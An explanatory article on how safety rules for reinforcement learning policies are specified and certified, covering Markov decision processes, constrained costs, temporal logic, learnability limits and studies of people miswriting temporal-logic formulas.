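# Safety specifications for reinforcement learning policies and the cost of certifying them

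## Policies, safety specifications and certificates

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward over time. The result is a *policy*, a rule that maps observations to actions, usually implemented today as a neural network. Engineers have trained policies to steer robots, drive cars and balance power grids, where a wrong action can break something or hurt someone.

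To show that a trained policy is safe, someone has to state precisely which behaviour counts as a violation and prove that the policy never produces it. These are separate problems, one of meaning and one of computation, and an engineer can solve either without being able to solve the other.

### The policy and its environment

The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) that this is a property of the model, not of the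 system it describes. A modeller can usually restore it by adding some of the past to the state (the robot's speed as well as its position, for example), which makes the state bigger.

A policy and such an environment form a *closed loop*. The policy maps the state to an action, the action moves the environment to a new state, and that state is the policy's next input. A robot that turns slightly too late, for example, is closer to the wall at its next reading and may be in a situation that rarely came up in training. Image classification has no such loop, since mislabeling one photograph does not affect the next. One run of the loop produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and the *horizon* is the number of steps over which a specification must hold.

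One can list the states individually in a table or describe each state by the values of several variables, and the choice matters a great deal when discussing how much computation certification requires. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. Its state has six features: the robot's location (five values), the tidiness of the lab (five values) and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is mail in the box. The corresponding table has 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 rows, and one more yes-or-no fact would double it. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives the simpler example of an administrator who looks after *n* machines, each either working or failed. There are $2^n$ states, which is about a thousand for ten machines and more than a billion for thirty.

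The number of variables is the *state dimension*. The number of states can be exponential in it, so the same algorithm can look fast or slow depending on which of the two its running time is measured against. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) reports that the time to find a good policy is polynomial in the number of states, but that the number of states is exponential in the size of the task's description. A claim that some check is "efficient" or "exponential" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the input is a table or a list of variables. Where each variable depends directly on only a few others, an algorithm can sometimes avoid the exponential growth by working on the short description without writing out the table.

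### A robot in front of a wall

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. At each step the policy receives 13 numbers: 11 distances from a laser scanner, plus the distance and heading of the target. If each number had only 100 distinguishable values, there would be $10^{26}$ possible inputs. For simplicity, the robot here has three actions (forward, left and right), as in the navigation example in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). The policy network outputs a score for each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. There is a wall ahead that the robot must not hit.

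A *safety specification* states precisely which behaviour counts as a violation. The rule about the wall, "must not hit it", is too imprecise to be one. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five competing definitions of safety, including the dictionary's protection from danger and the ability to return to every state already visited. Only one, in which people label some states unsafe and the agent never reaches them, comes close to the rule about the wall. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, find the phrase "as desired" just as ambiguous. They first fix a formal model, in which a behaviour is a sequence of states and a specification defines which sequences are acceptable.

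For the robot there are two natural specifications. A *single-decision property* has the form "for every input in this set, the policy's output is not in that set". The input set $X$ contains the readings that the sensors might return when the wall is directly ahead. One builds it by taking a typical reading and letting each number vary a little either way, to cover sensor noise, which gives a box in 13 dimensions. The second set, the *violating output set*, contains every output in which forward has the highest score. Writing $y_0, y_1, y_2$ for the scores of forward, left and right, the rule is

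$$\text{for all } x \in X: \quad \max(y_1, y_2) > y_0 .$$

The environment appears nowhere in it. This is a statement about the network alone.

A *trajectory property* is a rule about whole trajectories. Let $X_0$ be the set of states in which the robot may start and $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ the set of states in which it touches the wall. The rule is then

$$\text{for all } s_0 \in X_0 \text{ and all } t \le k: \quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}},$$

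where $k$ is the horizon. (The version in the survey by Marzari and colleagues has no upper limit on $t$.) Checking it takes a model of how the robot moves as well as the network: how far "forward" carries it, how quickly it turns. This rule is closer to what people mean by not hitting the wall, and it can fail while the single-decision property holds, for instance because the robot reaches the wall by way of readings outside the box.

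Even specialists can get the one-line rule wrong on paper, though it compares only three numbers. The survey defines the output set as the unsafe outputs, but its worked example fills that set with the desired condition, $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$. Marchesini and colleagues write "never select this action" as the requirement that its score be lower than every other score, which is too strict if read literally. Suppose forward is forbidden and scores 2, while left scores 1 and right scores 3. The robot correctly turns right, but the inequality fails because forward outscores left. Their count of violations also requires that the forbidden action be the one selected, so the results should not be affected.

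### Why the rule stands apart from the reward

A safety rule may need to be stated separately from the reward because adding a penalty, such as one for collisions, may not be enough to enforce it. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, use the term *behavioural preference* for a behaviour that designers want from a system but that is hard to enforce through a reward function alone. Their examples are a speed limit for simulated running robots, no overloads in a power grid, and no collisions for a mobile robot. The running robots earn reward in proportion to their velocity, so a policy that breaks the speed limit scores higher than one that keeps it. Marchesini and colleagues describe a similar conflict in simulations where the laser scanner registers an obstacle but the robot can pass through it, so cutting across may earn more than going round.

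A penalty can in principle settle such conflicts, but its size can be hard to choose. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a goal under up to three side rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker rule alone, every weight produced a policy that kept the rule. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced a policy that kept both and still did the task well, and with three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

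Their remedy is the *constrained Markov decision process*, a common tool in safe reinforcement learning. The designer adds one or more cost functions and sets a limit for each, and training looks for the highest-reward policy whose expected costs stay within those limits. The designer can then specify "on lava at most 1% of the time" without translating it into a weight. Because an expected cost is an average, any limit above zero permits some violations, which makes the constraint weaker than a rule that forbids them entirely.

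*ROSARL* (2023) objects to separating safety costs from reward. It argues that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, so designers should look for a better reward instead. This argument relies on the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give theoretical support for using reward alone in *Safe Value Functions*. They show that, under their conditions, there is always a finite penalty at which optimal behaviour for the task is also safe, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality.

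That result and the 343 failures are compatible. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find one. Roy and colleagues observe that weights set too high distract the agent from its main task, and Massiani and colleagues add that one often cannot compute the smallest penalty that would suffice. So a good reward may exist that an engineer cannot find. The dispute matters less for certification, because whatever signal shaped the policy, a proof needs a statement that is either true or false of it, and a total reward of 812 is not such a statement.

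### Proofs and test scores

A *certificate* is a proof that a policy meets its specification, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence. If the robot completes 1,000 test drives without touching the wall, that score covers only those 1,000 trajectories. A statistical certificate may rest on the same drives, but it also specifies how the tester draws the starting positions and how high the true collision rate could still be. ε-retrain, by Marzari and colleagues, criticizes the field's usual safety measure, the cost that a policy accumulates in test runs, as purely empirical and offering no guarantee that the policy adheres to the preference.

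A *verifier* is a program that searches for a violation or proves that there is none. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard form, in which the verifier takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition that describes the violating outputs. It returns SAT (for "satisfiable") if some permitted input leads to a violating output, and UNSAT if none does. The UNSAT answer is the certificate. Since a SAT answer doesn't show how common violations are, a separate measure, the *violation rate*, gives the share of permitted inputs on which the policy breaks the rule.

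Much of this work concerns networks built from *ReLU* units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, x)$, so it either passes the sum on or is off and outputs 0. In a small example from Marzari and colleagues, the input (1, 0) gives the two hidden units sums of 5 and −1. They output 5 and 0, and the final weighted sum is −5. If the rule is that the output must not be negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, this input violates it. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 inputs violate the rule, a rate of 87.7%. The network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off units, but it is difficult to check because the number of patterns can reach $2^n$ for *n* units.

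A verifier is *sound* if it never reports an unsafe policy as safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a tool with both properties eventually returns a definite SAT or UNSAT. This can take a long time, so many tools give up completeness for speed. They compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the range doesn't overlap the violating set, the policy is safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may be real or may come from overestimating the range. *Falsification*, which Manganaris and colleagues class among the weaker methods, only searches for counterexamples, so it can show that a policy is unsafe but not that it is safe.

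Sound verification does not ensure safety if the specification is wrong. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) warns that users may trust a system as "guaranteed safe" when they have misdescribed the environment or the safety property. Marchesini and colleagues report a milder form of this problem, finding it not uncommon for a policy in training to reach an unsafe state outside every input set the designers wrote down. Their method then adds a new property built from that state and the action that led to it.

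### What "exponential" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Five other classes come up in verification:

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof.
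- #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting how many such proofs there are.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

For a single decision of a ReLU network, the problem of deciding whether a violating input exists is in NP, because running the network on a proposed input shows whether it is a violation. Deciding whether the policy is safe is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is in coNP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and others that the search for a violating input is NP-complete, and they prove that counting the violating inputs, at finite numerical precision,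 is #P-complete.

When people say that an NP-complete problem "takes exponential time", they mean that all known algorithms do so in the worst case. Many individual networks may still be easy to verify. A polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems is impossible only if P differs from NP, which most researchers believe but no one has proved. For EXPTIME-complete problems, by contrast, mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

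Certifying the robot's policy can take more computation as the number of state variables, network units or steps in the horizon grows. The rule about trajectories involves both the number of steps and the robot's movement, while the rule about one decision involves neither. Any claim that a policy is safe therefore raises the questions of what to certify and how much computation certifying it takes.

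## Theory of specification: what each kind of safety rule can and cannot say

A designer who wants a robot to stay off the wall can specify this in at least six ways, from a penalty in the reward to a probability threshold on a temporal formula. This section presents the six in rough order of expressive power. The order is not strict because, for example, a limit on average cost is not a special case of a temporal formula. Each gives the wrong answer in some case where most designers would agree on the right one.

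### A penalty in the reward

Let $C(s,a)$ be 1 if a step violates the rule and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,C(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The inner bracket is a *Markov reward*, a single number that depends only on the current state and action.

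Suppose a designer accepts an expected collision cost of at most 0.1 per run and wants the highest task reward within that limit. Policy A costs 0.05 and earns 10, policy B costs 0.10 and earns 11, and policy C costs 0.20 and earns 100. The designer prefers B to A, and either of them to C. The penalised reward ranks A above C only if $10-0.05\lambda$ exceeds $100-0.20\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ to be above 600. It ranks B above A only if $\lambda$ is below 20, so no value of $\lambda$ gives the designer's ranking.

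Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that the problem extends beyond penalties of this form. If any Markov reward reproduces a ranking of policies built from several reward signals, then some weighted sum of those signals reproduces it too. Except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets, no weighted sum captures the objective of maximising one signal while keeping another above a threshold, so no Markov reward captures it either.

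This depends on what it means for a reward to "express" a task. If only the best policy matters, the problem disappears, because Skalse and Abate also show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward. To write that reward down, though, a designer would more or less have to know the policy already. They require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly because training on a complex task rarely finds the best one and may settle on a mediocre policy that the reward ranks too high. That standard seems right for deep reinforcement learning. An incorrect ranking may partly explain why Roy and colleagues found no penalty weights that worked for three rules at once.

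Abel and colleagues had already studied the question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They let the designer describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of fixed-length trajectories. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses, and they give efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct it if so. In one of their counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reproduces, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can separate them, since both always earn the same amount. But a designer can have good reason to care how a robot would act next to a wall that it normally avoids, in case someone pushes it there.

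Markov rewards generally can't express a kind of caution that matters for safety. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model such preferences by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that this can't be done by rewriting a Markov reward when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, because two rewards that rank all trajectories the same way have totals that differ only by a scale factor and a constant. Their proof covers every conceivable trajectory, and they concede that the rewriting can sometimes work in a particular environment, where many of those trajectories are impossible.

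The other limit concerns rules about what the robot *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start", which a robot can keep without ever going back. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as this rule does, but no single reward does so in every environment, because which states allow a return depends on how the environment works. To build the reward for one environment, the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can return, which takes the kind of detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

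### A limit on expected cost

The constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost out of the reward and gives it a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The cost has its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) calls this formulation the most popular way to model safe reinforcement learning. It handles policies A, B and C correctly. Many training methods for it still use a penalty, but they raise $\lambda$ while the cost is over the limit and lower it otherwise. Goodall and colleagues describe these methods as simple and flexible, but slow to converge, sensitive to their settings and prone to frequent violations during training.

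Two policies can have the same expected cost even if one has a few very bad runs and the other has many slightly bad ones. Without discounting, a policy that commits one violation in 10% of its runs and a policy that commits ten violations in 1% of its runs both have an expected cost of 0.1 violations per run. Treating them as equal is reasonable if each violation only scratches the robot's paint, but if a single violation is enough to destroy the robot's cargo, the first policy is ten times as likely to lose it.

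A simple repair is to end the episode at the first violation and assign it a cost of 1, as Berducci and Grosu (2022) do in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. No run can then cost more than 1, and without discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. The two policies now have expected costs of 0.1 and 0.01.

Discounting is harder to repair. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts only $0.99^{500}\approx 0.0066$ times as much as an immediate one. A policy that is certain to crash at step 500 therefore has a discounted cost of 0.0066, while a policy that crashes immediately in 1% of runs and never in the other 99% has a discounted cost of 0.01. A limit of 0.008 accepts the first policy and rejects the second, even though the second crashes in far fewer runs. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ in the reward doesn't help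 either, because it multiplies both costs.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) formalize and prove this in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They require a discounted reward that the designer can write without knowing the transition probabilities, and whose optimal policies are always optimal for the original rule. For the rule "reach the goal", they give a four-state environment in which no such reward exists, even if it may depend on the whole history of the run, and they note that the proof extends to safety rules. The result is consistent with the finding by Massiani and colleagues that a large enough penalty makes optimal behaviour safe under their conditions, because the size of that penalty may depend on the environment.

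Rewards averaged over an infinite run don't have this defect. The robot can receive a reward of 1 for every step before its first violation and 0 for every step after it. The long-run average is then 1 if it never violates the rule and 0 if it does, so the expected average equals the probability of staying safe. Alur and colleagues show that this translation works in every environment. Its drawback, discussed below, arises when the robot has to learn from samples.

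A limit of exactly zero also avoids both problems, because a cost that is never negative and averages zero must be zero in practically every run, however steep the discount. But such a limit is in effect a flat prohibition, which no policy can meet if the environment carries any unavoidable risk.

### A single-decision property

A rule about one decision leaves averages out altogether. With $X$ as the input set and $Y$ as the violating output set, it requires

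$$\text{for all } x\in X:\quad \pi(x)\notin Y .$$

This form can distinguish two policies that earn identical rewards because they differ only in a state they never reach. The rule applies to every input in $X$, whether or not the robot meets it in normal operation.

What it can't take into account is momentum. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall with speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a$ metres per second every second. Stopping takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the robot needs a distance of

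$$\frac{v}{a}\cdot\frac{v}{2}=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $a = 2$, the stopping distance is 0.25 metres at 1 metre per second, 1 metre at 2 metres per second and 4 metres at 4 metres per second. A policy can obey the rule "within half a metre of the wall, always brake as hard as possible" at every input in the set and still reach the half-metre line at 2 metres per second. It then brakes fully and hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. A verifier would correctly certify this policy, because the policy satisfies the rule.

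A better rule makes the braking zone depend on speed, so that the robot brakes whenever its distance to the wall is $v^2/(2a)$ or less. A later section proves that a robot following this rule stays safe indefinitely. But the rule requires speed to be among the policy's inputs, and the wheeled robot of Marchesini and colleagues, for example, doesn't receive it. The designer of such a robot would have to set the zone for the highest possible speed, which would stop the robot from creeping up to a shelf that it could approach safely.

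The robot that is half a metre from the wall at 2 metres per second isn't touching anything, so its state is still safe, but nothing it does can prevent the crash. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call a state *viable* if some policy starting there never reaches an unsafe state, and *irrecoverable* if it is safe but not viable. If the robot can brake but not steer, its irrecoverable states are those in which its distance from the wall is more than zero but less than $v^2/(2a)$. Some earlier methods avoided the issue by assuming that every safe state is viable. Luo and Ma count irrecoverable states among the main obstacles to safe reinforcement learning.

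Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on what the robot could do, as does whether the robot can return to the start. Skalse and Abate suggest a practical reason to state rules about what a robot could do explicitly. If a simulator underestimates the danger, a robot trained in it to avoid states from which it could quickly crash still has some safety margin, while one trained only to avoid crashing may have none.

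### A trajectory property

A trajectory property forbids any unsafe state within the first $k$ steps, so it takes momentum into account automatically. The policy that brakes at the half-metre line violates the property because its trajectory reaches the wall. If the horizon is unlimited, the property also excludes irrecoverable states, even if they are not listed as unsafe, because a robot that enters one must eventually crash.

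A rule with a finite horizon does not cover what happens after its last step, $k$. A robot that is half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second on step $k$ has satisfied the rule, but it crashes a moment later. The designer can extend the horizon, which only postpones the problem, or require the final state to be one from which the robot can still stop.

A robot that never moves satisfies "never collide" over any horizon. This is *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a policy meets a rule without ever doing what the rule was meant to govern. It is sometimes useful. Luo and Ma start their training method from a policy that is safe but earns only a trivial reward, because they want no violations while the robot learns. A single-decision property can also hold vacuously if its input set is empty or contains only readings that the sensors never return. In both cases the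 certificate is valid but nearly worthless, and a reader told only that the policy is "verified" can't tell.

The trajectory rule is also all or nothing. If a gust of wind has a one-in-a-billion chance of pushing the robot into the wall, both the careful policy and the reckless one violate the rule, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, began in the 1970s as a language for verifying systems such as computer programs. A formula starts from statements that are true or false in each state, such as "hit" or "at the target". It combines them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that refer to time:

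- *Always*, written $\mathsf{G}$. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hit}$ means that the robot never hits anything.
- *Eventually*, written $\mathsf{F}$. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{target}$ means that the robot reaches the target at some point.
- *Until*, written $\mathsf{U}$. The formula $\textit{slow}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{clear}$ means that the robot stays slow until it is clear of the loading bay, and that it does get clear at some point.

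A fourth operator, *next*, refers to the following step. The parked robot satisfies $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hit}$ but not $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hit}\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\textit{target}$, so adding the second clause removes that kind of vacuity. Operators can also nest. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses the standard pendulum swing-up task as $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, which lets the pendulum fall any number of times as long as it eventually stays up for good.

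Temporal formulas can also make a rule depend on the past. Goodall and colleagues use the example of a robot that must collect three items, then press a button, and after that avoid a dangerous zone forever. Whether the zone is forbidden depends on whether the robot has pressed the button, which can't be determined from its position. Software handles this by translating the formula into an *automaton*, a state machine that records how much of the formula the run has fulfilled so far, and adding the automaton's state to the environment's. These automata can be very large, which affects how much computation a proof takes. The last part of the task is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pressed}\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{zone})$, which a robot can again satisfy vacuously, by never pressing the button, even if it enters the zone.

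"Eventually" has no deadline. A robot that sits still for ten years and then drives to the target satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{target}$, and no finite recording can prove that a robot has violated it. A finite recording can refute $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hit}$ but never confirm it. LTL can express deadlines, but clumsily. Yang and colleagues point out that "this holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms, one for each step.

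Researchers have therefore designed more compact languages for runs of limited length. Berducci and Grosu use four keywords: *achieve* (reach a condition once), *conquer* (reach it and keep it), *ensure* (never break it) and *encourage* (keep it as often as possible). In their example, a cart balances a pole and has to get past an obstacle hanging over the track. The pole must never fall or touch the obstacle, so those rules use *ensure*. Keeping the pole close to upright is a matter of comfort, so that rule uses *encourage*, which counts as satisfied whatever happens. A strict comfort rule would make the task impossible because the cart has to tilt the pole to pass under the obstacle.

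LTL describes only what happens along a run, so it cannot express "always be able to return to the start." A related language called computation tree logic can express many statements about what is possible. LTL formulas are also easy to misread, and researchers have measured this problem in experiments with people.

### A probability threshold on a temporal formula

The most expressive of the six forms puts a probability in front of the formula. For a formula $\varphi$ and a threshold $q$, it requires

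$$\Pr_\pi(\varphi)\ \ge\ q ,$$

where the probability covers all the randomness in the environment and the policy. The gust of wind is no longer a problem. The careful policy might satisfy $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hit}$ with a probability of 0.999999 and the reckless one with a probability of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.99 separates them.

It also separates the two policies that had the same expected cost. The one with a single violation in 10% of its runs is safe with probability 0.90, and the one with ten violations in 1% of its runs is safe with probability 0.99, so a threshold of 0.95 rejects the first and admits the second. That is the wrong choice if one collision is a nuisance but ten in a row wreck the warehouse. Only the fraction of runs with a violation matters, however many violations each run contains. If the starting position is random, it also doesn't matter where the bad runs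 begin, so a robot that always crashes from one starting position in a hundred, and never from the others, passes a threshold of 0.99.

The threshold means little without a horizon. If a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing at each step, its probability of staying safe is about 90% over 1,000 steps, 37% over 10,000 steps and 0.005% over 100,000 steps. Over an infinite horizon, any constant risk above zero makes that probability zero.

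### Learning a safe policy from samples

That jump from 1 to 0 makes some safety rules impossible to learn with a guarantee. The standard guarantee is *PAC-MDP*, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". A learning algorithm doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to try actions and watch the results. It may output a new policy after every step. The algorithm is PAC-MDP if we can calculate a number $N$ in advance such that, with high probability, at most $N$ of the policies it ever outputs are noticeably worse than the best possible one. $N$ may depend on the number of states and actions, the rule, and the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for the class of safety specifications, which are rules of the form "always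 stay in safe states".

Their proof uses a tiny environment, which one can picture as a robot that chooses between two parking bays. It starts in the left bay and can stay there or move to the right bay for good. In one version of the environment, the left bay is safe, and in the right bay a truck hits the robot with probability $p$ at each step. In the other version, the bays are swapped. Over an infinite horizon, staying in the safe bay gives a safety probability of 1 and staying in the other gives 0, however small $p$ is. A policy that is close to the best in one version must nearly always stay in that version's safe bay, which makes it close to the worst in the other, so no policy is good in both.

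Suppose an algorithm guarantees, with probability 90%, that at most $N$ of its policies are bad. Let it run for $2N+1$ steps, and choose $p$ so small that the chance of seeing no collision during those steps is at least 90%. In each world, there is then at least an 80% chance that the guarantee holds and no collision occurs. But without a collision, the data look exactly the same in both worlds. The algorithm would therefore have to output mostly left-bay policies with probability at least 80% and mostly right-bay policies with probability at least 80% from the same data. This is impossible, because the two outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities add up to more than 1.

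If $p$ is one in a million, a robot that spends 10,000 steps in the dangerous bay has a 99% chance of finishing with a clean record. More testing would expose this $p$, but for any number of steps fixed in advance, some smaller $p$ would be too small to detect.

The underlying reason is that safety over an infinite horizon is not *robust*. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities can lead to a policy that looks optimal in the estimated environment but is certain to fail in the real one. Discounted rewards are robust because they give little weight to the distant future, where small errors accumulate. This discounting makes a discounted cost learnable, but it also makes it the wrong measure of safety. The long-run average reward described earlier captures safety exactly, so the impossibility result applies to it too.

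Yang and colleagues proved a more general result at about the same time. A temporal formula is learnable with this kind of guarantee, using a number of samples that grows only polynomially, if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Never hit the wall" and "eventually reach the target" both fail this test, and "don't hit the wall in the next 1,000 steps" passes. For every other formula they construct a pair of environments much like the parking bays, and show that an algorithm that may fail with probability at most $\delta$ needs at least

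$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.1$ that is about 1,600 samples when $p$ is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. They also ran several published algorithms on environments of this type, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 in one of them. The number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell, as the theorem predicts.

A finite horizon restores the guarantee because very small risks stop mattering. Over 1,000 steps, a risk of one in a million per step adds up to at most 0.1%, so an algorithm that misses this risk is off by at most 0.1%. Any risk large enough to matter will show up in a sample whose size one can calculate in advance.

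A known lower bound on the transition probabilities also helps. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. Then an action that has never failed in 10,000 attempts almost certainly can't fail, since an action with a 0.001 chance of failure would get through that many attempts only about once in 20,000 cases. Alur and colleagues list several methods with such guarantees, and one that instead requires the designer to know which transitions are possible. Such knowledge is plausible for a board game or a piece of software, but it's hard to see where it would come from for a robot among people.

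These theorems are about learning in an unknown environment, with a guarantee that must hold for every environment. They don't show that checking a finished policy against a known model is impossible, or even slow. Alur and colleagues observe that existing algorithms often learn temporal rules well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that the theory leaves out. Still, without a horizon or outside knowledge of the environment, a designer can't choose in advance a number of trial runs that would be enough to support a claim that a policy will never break a rule.

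### Rules over camera images

All six forms assume that someone can specify which states or inputs the rule covers. This is easy for a laser scanner, because a reading of 0.2 metres straight ahead means that something is 0.2 metres ahead. An 84 by 84 greyscale image has 7,056 brightness values, none of which means anything alone. A single-decision property would need an input set containing every image that shows a wall directly ahead, whether the wall is brick or glass, in sunlight or in fog, and nobody knows how to write that set as a list of inequalities. A designer can define a box around one photograph by letting each pixel vary slightly, but the box contains only noisy versions of that photograph and no other views of a wall.

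Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, conclude that safety only makes sense as a property of the true state, such as the positions of the car and the obstacles, and not of the raw input. They split the policy into two networks, one that estimates the state from the image and another that chooses an action from the estimate. They train the policy where the true state is available, for instance in a simulator. The safety rule is then an ordinary trajectory property.

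The certificate covers an attacker who alters each image by a limited amount. The method bounds the states that the first network could output under such alterations, finds every action that the second network could output for those states, and simulates the effects of those actions. If none of the simulated trajectories contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe from that starting point against any alteration within that limit.

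This makes the rule easy to write, but leaves the hard part to the network that estimates the state. The certificate covers small changes to images that the simulator produced, and a wall in an unfamiliar colour may not be a small change. Wu and colleagues also assume that one can easily tell when the system has entered an unsafe state. This is reasonable for a car that has crashed, but much less so for the irrecoverable states just before a crash, which the braking robot would have to recognise from the image while it still had room to stop.

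## Studies of people and projects: how written specifications go wrong

A designer may write down the wrong safety rule even if the formal language can express the right one. A verifier can't catch this mistake, because it checks whatever formula it receives. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, trace their interest in the problem to a research talk on robot planning. The talk opened with a short introduction to linear temporal logic that contained an error. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, although the audience had some knowledge of the logic.

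### Writing a temporal formula

Greenman and colleagues surveyed four groups over two years. They collected typical mistakes from the first group, 90 students, and turned them into test questions. The other three groups answered those questions: 57 students in a university course on applied logic, 29 researchers who already knew some temporal logic, and 11 students from a later year of the course, who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants had three tasks: judging whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula, putting formulas into English, and writing formulas for English sentences. The questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

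Judging sequences was fairly easy, especially for the researchers. The two translation tasks produced these shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The students did worst at writing formulas, which is what a designer has to do. The group of 57 had already attended four lectures on the logic and completed a lab session and two assignments before the test.

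The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". For example, the rule that a robot must stay out of a zone forever once it has pressed a button can be written $\mathsf{G}(\textit{pressed}\rightarrow\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{zone})$, where *pressed* is true only at the moment of pressing. Without the second $\mathsf{G}$, the formula forbids the zone only at that moment, so a verifier would certify a policy that drives the robot into the zone one step later.

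Another frequent error was reading too much into "eventually". To specify that an alarm sounds exactly once, someone might write $\mathsf{F}(\textit{alarm}\wedge\mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{alarm})$, where $\mathsf{X}$ means "in the next state". This formula requires only that there be a last alarm, so it allows any number of earlier ones. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 misunderstood "until". They thought that $\textit{slow}\;\mathsf{U}\;\textit{clear}$ permits a robot to crawl around the loading bay forever, but the formula also requires the robot to get clear eventually.

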